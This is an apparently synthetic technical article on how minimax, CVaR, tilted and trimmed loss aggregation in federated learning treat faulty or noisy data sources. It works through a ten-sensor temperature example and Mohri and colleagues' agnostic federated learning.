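# Worst-case aggregation of losses across different data sources, and what it does with faulty ones

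## Combining losses from many devices, and what counts as a faulty one

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave the devices or organisations that hold them. A central server keeps the model, and each participant sends the server changes to the model instead of its data. Because the data differ between participants, the model's average error differs too, and the system's designer must combine these errors into the single number that training reduces. Most systems use an average. A worst-case, or minimax, objective instead minimises the highest error among the participants. This helps participants whom an average would neglect, but it also gives the most influence to a participant whose error is high because a sensor has failed or someone has falsified the data. The server may be unable to tell these two kinds of participant apart.

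H. Brendan McMahan and colleagues first proposed the method for mobile phones. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (Wang, Charles and colleagues, 2021) lists later uses: next-word prediction on Google's phone keyboard, Apple's "Hey Siri" classifier, money-laundering detection at WeBank, and an Nvidia model that predicts how much oxygen COVID-19 patients will need. Some of these systems span millions of phones, each with a little data and an unreliable connection. Others connect a few hospitals or banks that the law may bar from sharing records. The same arithmetic applies when all the data sit on one machine in separate collections, such as the books, code and web pages used to train a language model. Here, "source" means any such device, institution or collection.

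### One round of training

The model has parameters w, and f_i(w) is the local loss of source i, the model's average error on that source's data. *Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data* (Pillutla, Laguel and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), in three steps. The server picks some of the sources at random and sends them the current model. Each chosen source runs a few steps of gradient descent on its own data, where each step moves w slightly in the direction that lowers f_i fastest. The sources then return their updated models, and the server averages them into the next shared model.

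If every source participates and takes one step, this is exactly gradient descent on the average loss. Taking several steps approximates that and needs less communication. Either way, a rule for combining losses amounts to a rule for weighting each source's update, because the gradient of a weighted sum of losses is the same weighted sum of the local gradients.

The server can check little of this because it never sees the raw data. Many systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates. In the phone setting, as Wang and colleagues note, designers typically assume that a device has no identifier and may take part only once, so the server cannot build up a record of how each device has behaved. Where a rule needs the local loss, the source computes and reports that too.

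### Six ways to combine the losses

Suppose there are n sources with fixed non-negative weights p_i that sum to one. The right-hand column of the table gives the weight each rule places on source i's gradient. For the power rule, this is the weight before rescaling the weights to sum to one.

| Rule | Objective to minimise | Weight on source i |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Σ p_i f_i(w) | p_i, whatever the loss |
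| Maximum | max_i f_i(w) | 1 for the highest loss, 0 for the rest |
| CVaR over sources | mean of the αn highest f_i(w) | 1/(αn) for those, 0 for the rest |
| Power q | Σ p_i f_i(w)^(q+1) / (q+1) | p_i f_i(w)^q |
| Exponential tilt t | (1/t) log[(1/n) Σ exp(t f_i(w))] | exp(t f_i(w)) / Σ_j exp(t f_j(w)) |
| Trimming | mean of the n − k lowest f_i(w) | 1/(n − k) for those, 0 for the k highest |

In the weighted average, p_i is usually source i's share of all the examples, which biases the model towards sources with a lot of data. *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) points out that equal weights instead bias the model towards the most common kind of source.

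A weighted average of the losses cannot exceed the largest loss, so max_i f_i(w) equals the highest value of Σ λ_i f_i(w) over all mixture weights λ_i, which are non-negative, sum to one and determine how much each source counts. Minimising the maximum therefore means minimising the loss on the least favourable mixture of the sources. Mehryar Mohri and colleagues brought this objective to federated learning in 2019 under the name agnostic federated learning.

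Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called the superquantile, averages the losses of the worst α share of sources instead of taking only the largest loss. Pillutla and colleagues show that this is equivalent to searching for the least favourable mixture while capping each weight λ_i at 1/(αn). The result is the plain average at α = 1, where every weight must equal 1/n, and the maximum at α = 1/n, where one source can take all the weight.

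The power rule also ranges from the average loss to the largest loss, but it has no cut-off. At q = 0 it is the average, and as q grows the largest loss dominates the sum. In experiments by Li and colleagues, it reduced the variance of accuracy across devices by 45% on average while overall accuracy stayed the same.

Exponential tilt is the only one of the six rules that can give extra weight to either high or low losses, depending on the sign of its parameter t. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, show that it tends to the average loss as t approaches 0, to the maximum as t goes to plus infinity, and to the minimum as t goes to minus infinity. They define it first over single examples and then over groups, and a source is one kind of group. For a class of models that includes linear and logistic regression, they prove that raising a positive t never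 increases the highest loss, but never decreases the average loss either.

Trimming leaves out the k highest losses and averages the rest. It is CVaR turned upside down. Keep the same cap on the mixture weights, with αn = n − k, but look for the mixture with the lowest combined loss where CVaR looks for the highest, and the answer is the trimmed mean. (Some systems trim the updates themselves, dropping the most extreme values in each coordinate, and never look at losses.)

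The maximum, CVaR, the power rule and positive tilt all give a source more weight as its loss rises, while trimming and negative tilt give it less. All of them set the weights using only the size of the losses.

### Three reasons for a high loss

The local loss f_i(w) has two parts. The noise floor, f_i*, is the lowest loss that any model in the class can reach on source i. The regret, or excess loss, is the remainder, f_i(w) − f_i*.

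An honest but unusual source has high regret. Its data are sound and some model would fit them, but the current model does not because it was trained mostly on data of another kind. *Superquantiles at Work* (2022) gives a small regression example with five devices, where one device's points follow a different pattern from the rest. Minimising the average loss gives the ordinary least-squares curve for the pooled data, which is little affected by that device's points. Minimising the superquantile gives a curve about equally far from that device's points and the others'. A worst-case objective is meant to help such sources, which might be a person with an uncommon accent or a hospital with an uncommon patient population.

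An honest but noisy source has a high noise floor, so its loss stays high however much weight it gets. An example is a clinic whose old scanner produces images too grainy for any model to read well. A maximum rule can keep putting all the weight on that clinic throughout training, which makes the model worse for the other sources without improving it for the clinic.

A faulty source has a high loss because its data or messages do not reflect the task. Giving it more weight does harm, since a model that fits the faulty data better will usually fit everyone else's worse. Splitting the loss into floor and regret does not reliably identify the fault. A source that has swapped two labels throughout may have a very low floor, because a model can learn the swapped labels perfectly well. Its regret then looks like that of the honest but unusual source. In the five-device regression, the superquantile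 curve would be the same if the odd points came from a broken sensor.

Faults differ in how much harm they can do. A breakdown, such as a stuck sensor or a corrupted file, produces bad data unintentionally. Wrong labels come from a source that follows the protocol but has badly annotated data. These errors can be systematic, which makes them easier to learn and so more harmful than scattered errors. A Byzantine source (the term comes from distributed computing) can send anything and coordinate with other sources. If the aggregation rule gives more weight to high losses, the source can gain weight by reporting a high loss, even if its actual loss is low. Under trimming, it can report an ordinary loss to avoid being removed and still send a corrupted update.

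When some sources may be Byzantine, it no longer makes sense to minimise the combined loss of all of them. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, instead aim for the model that minimises the total loss of the honest sources. Earlier work had shown that a system with up to b Byzantine sources out of n can find this model exactly only if any n − 2b of the sources have the same best model as any group of n − b that contains them. Roughly, this is because the server may mistakenly discard b honest sources and keep b Byzantine ones, so the remaining n − 2b honest sources must be enough to determine the answer. Sources with identical data distributions meet this condition, but real sources rarely have identical distributions. Liu and colleagues therefore allow the two groups' best models to differ by up to ε. Some algorithm can then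 guarantee a result within 2ε of the honest optimum, but if the best models can differ by more than ε, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a result within ε. The differences between honest sources (their heterogeneity), which made a worst-case objective attractive, thus also limit how well any defence can work.

### Two meanings of "robust"

The word "robust" is used both for rules that give high losses more weight and for rules that give them less. The two uses come from different problems, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest account of how they relate.

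Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) starts from clean training data and worries about what comes afterwards. The statistician picks a model. Then an adversary, usually "nature", picks the distribution on which the model will have to perform, from a set of distributions near the training data. The model should have the lowest loss under the worst such choice:

min over w, max over Q near the data, of the expected loss under Q.

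Blanchet and colleagues show that an adversary that can only slightly reweight the training examples changes each example's weight in proportion to how far that example's loss lies above or below the mean. The resulting objective is approximately the mean loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation, so this kind of DRO penalises uneven performance. Guarding against the worst case is an older idea, found in Abraham Wald's minimax rule for statistical decisions and, in political philosophy, in John Rawls's concern for the worst off. In economists' version, a cautious person judges each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of plausible probabilities. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, treat DRO as the data-driven form of that rule.

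In robust statistics the adversary moves first. It contaminates the data, the statistician sees only the contaminated version, and the model then has to perform on the original, clean distribution. Huber, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted 1992), founded much of the field with a simple model of the damage:

observed distribution = (1 − ε) × true distribution + ε × anything.

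A fraction ε of the data comes from an arbitrary contaminating distribution, and the statistician does not know which points those are. Even one such point can move an ordinary mean arbitrarily far. To limit this effect, Huber used the squared error for points within a distance k of the estimate and a penalty that grows only linearly beyond it. A point's pull on the estimate then grows with distance up to k and stays constant after that, so beyond k its weight relative to the squared loss is k divided by its distance. The resulting estimator is a compromise between the mean and the median. It is also minimax, because for normal data with symmetric contamination it has the smallest worst-case variance (in large samples) among estimators that shift along with the data.

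Later authors allowed stronger adversaries, such as an adaptive one that inspects the clean sample and then replaces a fraction ε of it with points of its choosing. Byzantine sources behave more like this adversary, whereas Huber's model is closer to breakdowns and careless labelling.

Both DRO and robust statistics assume an adversary, but the order of moves determines how to treat a high loss. In DRO the adversary moves after the statistician, so pessimism is sensible because a high loss marks a weakness that future data may expose. In robust statistics the adversary has already corrupted the data, so some optimism is reasonable. A natural strategy is to search near the observed data for a cleaner distribution that a model fits well, which turns the min-max into a min-min. Trimming does this by reweighting points, while *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet,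 Li and colleagues, 2024) does it by moving them. Its estimator of a mean starts with the point that has the largest loss and shifts it back towards the bulk of the data. The terminology doesn't reflect this difference between the fields. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Huber coined the phrase "distributional robustness" and used it for protection against outliers.

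A worst-case objective over sources is a form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO). It treats the training sources as trustworthy examples of what the model may meet later, so a faulty source makes it prepare the model for data like that source's. The losses alone can't determine whether to raise or lower a high-loss source's weight. Li and colleagues note that their tilted loss with a negative t finds a good line while ignoring the outliers, which is the wrong thing to do if there is reason to think the outliers matter. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan, 2025) uses negative tilt for a task where the outliers were known to be adversarial, and positive tilt for one where the rare examples were the ones to detect.

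The same system can face both problems, with contamination before training and a shift in the data after it. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, treat the two separately and warn against using one mechanism for both. They note that CVaR puts all its weight on the examples with the largest losses, which makes it the opposite of robust estimation. Their method cleans the estimates that training relies on and guards against the later shift with a penalty on large parameters. It solves the DRO problem for the clean distribution to within an error proportional to √ε, where ε is the fraction of examples, not sources, that are corrupted. The proof covers models built on a linear predictor with convex losses that grow at most linearly.

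## A worked example: ten sensors, one of them faulty

Ten devices, each with a temperature sensor, sit in different rooms of one building. Together they train a model that consists of a single number w, which predicts the reading in any room. All readings are in degrees above 20°C. Nine sensors read 0 and the tenth reads 10. With squared error as the loss, each of the nine has local loss w² and the tenth has (w − 10)². Setting w = 0 fits the nine perfectly and w = 10 fits the tenth, but no value fits all ten, so the trained value of w depends on how the server combines the losses.

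The calculation is the same whether the tenth room is a boiler room that really is at 30°C or an ordinary room whose sensor reads ten degrees too high.

### The answer under each rule

Suppose the tenth sensor carries a share λ of the total weight and the other nine carry the rest. The combined loss is then (1 − λ)w² + λ(w − 10)², which is lowest at w = 10λ. Dividing any rule's answer by ten therefore gives the tenth sensor's share of the weight under that rule.

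The plain average gives the faulty tenth sensor a weight of 1/10, so w = 1. CVaR over the worst half averages the five highest losses. For any w below 5, these are the losses of the tenth sensor and four of the others, so the tenth has weight 1/5 and w = 2. Minimizing the maximum loss gives w = 5, where the tenth sensor's loss equals that of each of the others. Trimming one sensor removes the tenth and gives w = 0.

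The power rule takes a little more algebra. Its slope is zero where 9w^(2q+1) = (10 − w)^(2q+1), which gives

w = 10 / (1 + 9^(1/(2q+1))).

This is 1 at q = 0, 3.25 at q = 1 and 4.50 at q = 5. It approaches the minimax answer slowly, reaching 4.90 only at about q = 27. Exponential tilt has no such formula, but its answer is easy to find numerically by solving log(9w/(10 − w)) = t(100 − 20w).

The last column of the table anticipates the next step, in which the tenth device's readings also become noisy.

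| Rule | w | Typical device's loss | Tenth device's loss | w if the tenth has a noise floor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming one device | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Tilt, t = −0.1 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 81 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst half | 2 | 4 | 64 | 2 |
| Power, q = 1 | 3.25 | 10.5 | 45.6 | 4.4 |
| Tilt, t = 0.1 | 4.09 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 8.2 |
| Power, q = 5 | 4.50 | 20.3 | 30.2 | 7.4 |
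| Maximum | 5 | 25 | 25 | 10 |

Minimizing the maximum loss instead of the average loss cuts the tenth sensor's loss by 56 but raises the loss of each of the other nine by 24, or 216 in total. The average loss rises from 9 to 25.

The table does not show that the negatively tilted objective has a second, shallower minimum very close to w = 10, where the model fits the tenth device and treats the other nine as outliers. At t = −0.1, gradient descent started above about 6.4 ends up there. Trimming one device creates no such minimum in this example.

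The minimax answer gives the tenth device half the weight, although it is only one of ten devices. For any fixed model, the maximum puts all the weight on the device with the highest loss. Below w = 5 that is the tenth device, and training on its loss raises w. Above w = 5 any of the other nine can take all the weight, and training lowers w again. Only an even split of the weight between the tenth device and the other nine keeps w at 5. The gradient jumps from −10 to +10 at that point, so training with a fixed step size tends to hover around the answer without settling. *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026) describes the same difficulty in general terms, explaining that small random errors can change the direction of the update a lot when several clients have nearly equal worst losses.

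The number of ordinary devices doesn't affect the result under the maximum. With 999 ordinary devices and one odd one, the average gives w = 0.01, CVaR over the worst half gives 0.02, and the power rule with q = 1 gives 0.91. The maximum still gives 5, and the odd device still has half the weight even though it is now only a thousandth of the network.

### When the tenth sensor is noisy as well

Faulty sensors often give erratic readings. In *Sensor Faults*, Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan show an accelerometer whose readings vary more once its supply voltage drops too low. If the tenth sensor's readings scatter around 10 with variance c, its expected loss is (w − 10)² + c. No choice of w can bring this loss below c, so c is a noise floor.

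The average takes no notice of this, because adding a constant to a loss leaves its gradient alone. CVaR and trimming don't react either, since they use the losses only to rank the devices, and the tenth device already ranked highest. The maximum does react. Setting w² = (w − 10)² + c gives

w = 5 + c/20,

and the weight on the tenth device is 1/2 + c/200. At c = 100, a standard deviation of ten degrees, the model reaches w = 10 and the tenth device has all the weight. Compared with staying at w = 5, each of the nine ordinary devices sees its loss go from 25 to 100, while the tenth device's loss falls only from 125 to 100. More noise than this changes nothing further, because the model already fits the tenth device as well as any model can. The power rule and positive tilt shift in the same direction, and at the settings in the table the tilt moves further.

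Noise alone would do no harm here. If the tenth sensor's readings scattered around 0 like the rest, its loss would be w² + c, and every rule in the table would give w = 0. The noise floor matters because it amplifies the effect of the tenth sensor's readings being centered away from 0.

*Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) points out that, for squared loss in general, minimising the worst loss can favour a model that does well on distributions with very noisy labels, even if another model is much closer to the truth on every distribution. Subtracting each device's floor from its loss before comparing (using regret) would bring the answer here back to 5, but the server would have to know the floor.

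Something very similar happened in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small language model to imitate three expert models, one each for mathematics, code and following instructions. The loss in each domain measured how far the small model's predictions were from the expert's, and these losses naturally differ in scale. A standard worst-case method using the raw losses eventually gave the whole training budget to code, where the loss was inherently large. Instruction following got almost nothing, although it had slipped furthest from its own best level.

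Dividing each loss by its starting level removed the difference in scale but did not protect the weights from spikes. When the code loss spiked to about thirty times its usual level, the code domain's weight rose from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high until the end of training, even though code was no longer the worst domain. The method multiplies its previous weights by a factor that grows with the latest loss, so one bad reading affects every later step. A sensor that gives faulty readings for a minute could have the same effect on a server that sets its weights this way. Chen and colleagues instead measure each domain against its own best level so far and clip sudden spikes before updating the weights.

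### A loss that no model can change

Now suppose the tenth device has crashed and returns a loss of 100 and an update of zero every round, whatever model it receives. The largest loss in the network is then the larger of w² and 100, which equals 100 for every w from −10 to 10. All these models are therefore equally good under the minimax objective, even though w = 0 fits the nine working devices perfectly and w = 10 gives each of them a loss of 100.

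Gradient training therefore stalls inside that range, because the crashed device has all the weight and its gradient is zero. A model that starts at w = 8 stays there. A model that starts at w = 15 improves at first, because the working devices then have the highest losses, but with small steps it stops at about w = 10, where the working devices' losses are as high as they get among the tied models.

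Training still reaches w = 0 from either starting point under every other rule in the table, because each rule gives the working devices some weight. CVaR over the worst half, for example, gives four working devices a combined 4/5 of the weight. But if five of the ten devices crashed like this, they would fill the worst half, and training could stall as it does under the maximum.

A working sensor can produce the same flat loss if its data, like a record of coin tosses, contains no pattern that this class of models can learn.

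### The same numbers with an honest device and a broken one

If the tenth room in the first calculation, which had no added noise, really is a boiler room, then the right-hand loss in each row measures how badly the model serves someone. The boiler-room prediction is nine degrees too low under the average and ten under trimming. The maximum makes a real tradeoff, reducing that error to five degrees but making predictions five degrees too high in every other room. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the worst-served room matters.

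If the sensor is broken, the tenth room is at 20°C like the others, and its true loss is w². The reported loss of (w − 10)² doesn't reflect what anyone in that room experiences. Trimming then gives the correct temperature, while minimizing the average loss puts every room off by one degree. Minimizing the maximum loss puts all ten rooms off by five degrees and benefits none of them.

The server receives the same losses and gradients in both cases, so any rule that uses only these must give the same answer. If it picks a w between 0 and 10, the boiler room's prediction is off by 10 − w degrees in the honest case, and every room's is off by w degrees in the broken case. The two errors add up to ten, so at least one of them is five or more. (Theorists have proved general versions of this argument for learning from many sources.)

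The best choice of w depends on the probability p that the tenth sensor is honest. If the operator wants the lowest expected average loss over the ten rooms, counting true temperatures, the best choice is w = p, which lies between trimming, at 0, and the average, at 1. If the operator cares only about the worst-served room, the best choice is w = 10p as long as p is at most 1/2, and w = 5 after that. At p = 0.2, for example, it is w = 2. So even this operator should use the minimax answer, w = 5, only if the tenth sensor is at least as likely to be honest as broken.

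That probability has to come from somewhere other than the losses, and it is hard to get. Sharma and colleagues describe miscalibrated sensors that add a constant to every reading. The temperature still rises by day and falls at night, so the data look normal. Detecting this fault without known true values or a model of what the sensor should read was still an open problem when they wrote. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, also note that a sensor can stay biased or stuck at its last valid reading and still look plausible.

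Past fault rates are only a rough guide. Sharma and colleagues found that spikes, noise and stuck values affected less than 0.01% of readings in one six-month dataset and close to 20% in a three-month one. They also tested detection methods that compare a sensor with its neighbours, which work where neighbouring sensors should agree but would also flag correct readings from a boiler room. They point out that without true values, a "fault" is strictly only a departure from what was expected.

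### The breakdown point

So far the broken sensor has been wrong by ten degrees. If it reads M instead, the w that minimises the largest squared error is M/2, halfway between the lowest and highest readings. Statisticians call this point the midrange, and one sensor can move it arbitrarily far.

The breakdown point expresses this as a number. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in 1968, and David Donoho and Peter Huber adapted it to finite samples in 1983. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, define the finite-sample version as the smallest share of the data that someone must replace to push the estimate arbitrarily far. For the midrange of ten readings this is 1/10, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of readings grows. Other authors use the largest share an estimate can withstand, which for the midrange is zero at any sample size. By that definition, *Investigation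 of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) gives the median of ten readings a breakdown point of 0.4, because four bad readings can't push it arbitrarily far but five can. The median's breakdown point approaches 1/2 as the sample grows. According to *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017), 1/2 is the highest possible value for equivariant estimators, which are roughly those that move with the data when all the readings shift.

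The mean's breakdown point is also zero, so on this measure the average is no safer than the maximum, but a faulty reading moves it less. One sensor reading M moves the mean of ten readings by M/10 and the midrange by M/2. With a thousand sensors, the midrange moves 500 times as far as the mean. *Learning by Minimizing the Sum of Ranked Range* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) finds a similar ordering for losses over single examples, where outliers affect the average, the maximum and the mean of the k highest losses, and affect the maximum most. Leaving out the highest losses removes the outliers completely, but only if their share is known. In the ten-device network, trimming one device is enough if one sensor is broken. If two sensors read M, one of them stays in and w becomes M/9, which again has no limit.

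The breakdown point doesn't measure how far faulty readings can move an estimate before it breaks down. Ke and Avella Medina define the m-sensitivity to measure this, as the furthest an estimate can move when m readings change arbitrarily. Huber's estimator, for example, caps a reading's pull once the reading is more than a set distance from the estimate. Suppose that distance is one degree and ten sensors all read 0. If one breaks and shifts the estimate by w degrees, it pulls with a force of at most 1 while the nine good sensors pull back with a force of 9w, so w can't exceed 1/9. With two, three and four broken sensors the limits are 0.25, 0.43 and 0.67 of a degree, and with five there is no limit.

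The cap limits an accurate sensor in the same way. If the tenth room is a boiler room, its sensor can still move the estimate by only a ninth of a degree, so the prediction for that room is 9.9 degrees too low.

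## Agnostic federated learning: training for the worst mixture of clients

The operator of the ten sensors knows that the model will be used in the same ten rooms, each counting equally. Few federated systems have that certainty. A phone may join training only while it is charging and online, so the phones that supply most of the data may not be the ones on which people later use the model. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, imagine training data that come mostly from expensive phones, 70% of whose owners are software engineers or other technical users. If most phones in use are of another kind, with only 5% technical users, a model fitted to the pooled data suits the owners of expensive phones better than it suits most of the people who use it.

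### The unknown mixture

Pooled training assumes that the model will meet the sources in proportion to their data. If source i has m_i of the m examples, its share is p_i = m_i/m, and the target is the mixture with weights p_i. Mohri and colleagues assume only that the target is some mixture of the sources, with unknown weights λ_i from an allowed set Λ. They choose the model with the lowest loss on the least favourable of these:

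min over w of max over λ in Λ of Σ λ_i f_i(w).

"Agnostic" means that λ is unknown. Unlike pooled training, this method guarantees that the model's loss on any mixture in Λ is at most the value of this expression. If Λ contains every mixture, the guarantee also covers the one made up entirely of a broken sensor's data. Meeting it there raises the model's loss on other mixtures, even if nobody will ever need the model to work on that sensor's data.

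If Λ contains every mixture, this is the same as minimising the highest loss of any single source. For a fixed model, the sum is linear in λ, so it is largest when the source with the highest loss has all the weight.

Mohri and colleagues describe the problem as a game in which a learner picks w to lower the loss and nature picks λ to raise it. At the equilibrium neither can gain by moving alone. When the losses are convex, von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the order of the players doesn't matter:

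min over w of max over λ = max over λ of min over w.

The right-hand side takes the lowest loss that any model can reach on each mixture, then picks the mixture where that loss is highest. The equilibrium weights are therefore those of the mixture that is hardest to fit. In the sensor network, when the tenth sensor has weight λ, the best model has a loss of 100λ(1 − λ). This peaks at λ = 1/2, which is why the tenth sensor got half the weight. A noise floor of c on that sensor adds a term cλ, which moves the peak further towards it. A mixture can be hard to fit because honest sources disagree or because one source supplies noise, and the objective treats both cases alike.

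### The algorithm

The training method, Stochastic-AFL, starts from some w and λ and repeats three steps.

1. Draw some examples and estimate two gradients. The gradient in w is Σ λ_i ∇f_i(w), so each source counts according to its present weight. The gradient in λ_i is simply f_i(w), the source's loss.
2. Take a small step in w down its gradient and a small step in λ up its own. Each weight grows by the step size times that source's loss.
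3. Replace the new weights, which no longer sum to one, with the nearest point in Λ. If Λ contains every mixture, this means subtracting the same amount from each weight and setting any negative result to zero. (The same kind of projection keeps w within its allowed range.)

Suppose two sources have equal weights and losses of 1 and 3, and the step size for λ is 0.1. The weights go from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.8, and subtracting 0.2 from each gives 0.4 and 0.6. Adding a constant to one loss would change this result unless the same constant were added to the other. The source with the highest loss gains weight at every step until another source has a higher loss or it has all the weight, whether or not the extra training reduces its loss.

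After T steps, the algorithm outputs the average of all the models it has produced, which averages out the hovering around w = 5 in the sensor example. Mohri and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the expected gap between this average model's worst-case loss and the best achievable one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

The estimate of the gradient in λ that needs the least computation uses one example from one source, with the source drawn uniformly. The entry for that source is n times the example's loss, where n is the number of sources, and the other entries are zero. This estimate is correct on average but very noisy when there are many sources, and a single mislabelled example can greatly increase its source's weight. Drawing one example from every source reduces the variance by a factor of n.

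### What the guarantee assumes

The server has only samples from each source, so a model could do well on the training data of every mixture and badly on new data. Mohri and colleagues bound the difference. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every model in the class and every λ in Λ,

loss on new data ≤ training loss + 2R(λ) + Mε + M √[ s(λ) log(N/δ) / 2m ].

Here M is the largest possible loss, and N is the number of points needed to cover Λ to within a distance ε. R(λ), the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the model class could fit pure noise in a sample weighted by λ. The skewness s(λ) is the new part:

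s(λ) = Σ λ_i² / p_i = 1 + Σ (λ_i − p_i)² / p_i.

The last sum is the chi-squared divergence between the mixture weights and the data shares. When the weights equal the shares, s(λ) = 1 and the bound is the usual one for m examples. When source i has all the weight, s(λ) = m/m_i, and the last term is as large as if that source's m_i examples were all the data. In one of the paper's experiments, one source contains 413 of the 32,561 people. Putting all the weight on that source makes the skewness about 79 and the last term about nine times as large as under pooled training.

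A minimax objective can fail even when no source is faulty, if a small source has a high loss by chance. When there are many phones, Mohri and colleagues suggest clustering similar ones instead of treating each phone as a source.

The bound assumes that each source's examples are independent draws from that source's distribution. A sensor that always reads ten degrees too high can meet this assumption. In that case, the bound implies that the model will do about as well on future wrong readings as on past ones.

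### Keeping the weights near the data shares

Since skewness weakens the bound, Mohri and colleagues subtract a penalty for it from the quantity that nature maximises (they also penalise complex models). Nature now maximises

Σ λ_i f_i(w) − μ Σ (λ_i − p_i)² / p_i,

where μ sets the strength. As long as no weight reaches zero, a little calculus gives the answer for fixed losses:

λ_i = p_i [1 + (f_i(w) − f̄(w)) / 2μ],

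where f̄(w) is the average loss under the data shares. A source starts from its share of the data and gains in proportion to how far its loss exceeds the average, the same pattern that Blanchet and colleagues found for single examples.

In the network of ten sensors with equal amounts of data, the penalised answer works out at

w = (μ + 45) / (μ + 9).

This falls from the minimax answer of 5 at μ = 0 to 3 at μ = 9, and approaches the average's answer of 1 as μ grows. If the tenth sensor's readings also have variance 100, w is 10 at μ = 0 and 5.5 at μ = 9, so the penalty reduces the effect of the noise floor but doesn't remove it.

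The penalty matters more in a large network. With 999 ordinary sensors and one odd one, the plain maximum still gives w = 5, but with μ = 9, w is about 0.065. A source with a thousandth of the data no longer gets half the weight just because its loss is somewhat higher. The same formula applies if the odd sensor is correctly reporting the heat of a boiler room, and the room's occupants would then get a prediction almost ten degrees too low.

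Mohri and colleagues also allow for a prior over λ, adding its logarithm to the objective to favour the more likely mixtures. They intend the prior to reflect knowledge about where people will use the model. An operator with records of which makes of sensor tend to fail could use the same term to express doubts about a source, information that the losses don't contain.

### A source of coin flips

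To show that pooled training can fail even with unlimited data, Mohri and colleagues construct an example with two sources of equal size. Every example has the same input, so the model is a single number q, the probability that it gives to label 1. In source 1 the label is always 1. In source 2 it is a fair coin flip. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so the two local losses are

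f_1 = −log q and f_2 = −½ log q − ½ log(1 − q).

Three quarters of the pooled labels are 1, so pooled training predicts q = 3/4. The coin flip's loss is lowest at q = 1/2, where it equals log 2, or about 0.693. Source 1 has the same loss there, so every other prediction has a higher maximum loss and q = 1/2 is the minimax answer.

| Training | q | Loss on source 1 | Loss on source 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
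| Pooled | 3/4 | 0.288 | 0.837 | 0.562 |
| Minimax | 1/2 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The highest loss falls by 0.144, which is the improvement the example is meant to show. But the model achieves this by predicting 1/2, which is what someone would guess before seeing any data. Its loss on source 1, where a model could be right every time, more than doubles.

If the coin flip has weight λ_2, a share 1 − λ_2/2 of the labels in the mixture are 1, and the best prediction equals that share. This is 1/2 only when λ_2 = 1, so the coin flip has all the weight at the equilibrium. The algorithm gets there because the coin flip's loss exceeds source 1's by ½ log[q/(1 − q)], which is positive for every prediction q above 1/2, so λ_2 keeps rising until the model predicts 1/2. With 99 sources that always have label 1 and a single coin flip, pooled training gives a prediction of 0.995, while minimax training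 still gives 1/2.

The example thus works against the method as soon as one asks what source 2 is. If it stands for people whose behaviour really is unpredictable, the model has neglected source 1 in order to bring source 2 to a loss that reflects only its own randomness. If it stands for a device whose labelling software has broken and assigns labels at random, nobody benefits at all. (Minimising the highest regret would give q = 4/5.)

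Mohri and colleagues come close to this point when they discuss fairness. They distinguish bias in the training procedure, as when a model sees mostly images of certain races, from bias in the data, as when the salaries in a data set are consistently lower for women whatever their education. Their method reduces the first kind but, they state, does nothing about the second. A faulty source has wrong data, so its problem is of the second kind. The coin flip shows that the method can also make this problem worse by giving the bad data more weight than pooled training would.

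### The first experiments

Mohri and colleagues ran three experiments, all with honest sources. In the first, a model predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. The 413 people with doctorates form one source, and the other 32,148 people form the second. The second experiment uses pictures of clothing, with shirts, pullovers and T-shirts as three sources. In the third, a model predicts the next word in film dialogue and in a standard collection of written documents. The measure in this experiment is perplexity, the exponential of the loss, where lower is better.

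| Experiment | Source | Pooled | Minimax | Trained on that source alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, accuracy (%) | Doctorate | 69.6 | 71.5 | 73.6 |
| | No doctorate | 82.2 | 80.2 | 82.3 |
| Clothing, accuracy (%) | Shirts | 71.2 | 74.5 | – |
| | Pullovers | 87.8 | 87.6 | – |
| | T-shirts | 86.2 | 84.9 | – |
| Next word, perplexity | Documents | 97.0 | 86.3 | 84.0 |
| | Conversation | 62.5 | 78.5 | 61.0 |

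The minimax model does better on the hardest source each time. On clothing, it also raises overall accuracy slightly, from 81.8% to 82.3%, though accuracy on shirts had a spread of six to eight points across the 50 runs.

The last column gives a rough idea of what is attainable on each source, and so of the regret. In the income experiment, the pooled model does four points worse for people with doctorates than a model trained only for them. The minimax model is about two points short for each group, which looks like a fair compromise. In the language experiment, documents seem to have the higher floor, since the specialist models reach a perplexity of 84.0 on documents and 61.0 on film dialogue. The pooled model's perplexity on documents is 15% above the specialist's. The minimax model reduces this gap to 3%, but its perplexity on film dialogue is 29% above the specialist's. As in the coin-flip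 example, though more mildly, minimax training has helped the source with the higher floor and made the largest shortfall worse, here nearly doubling it.

### Fewer messages between server and clients

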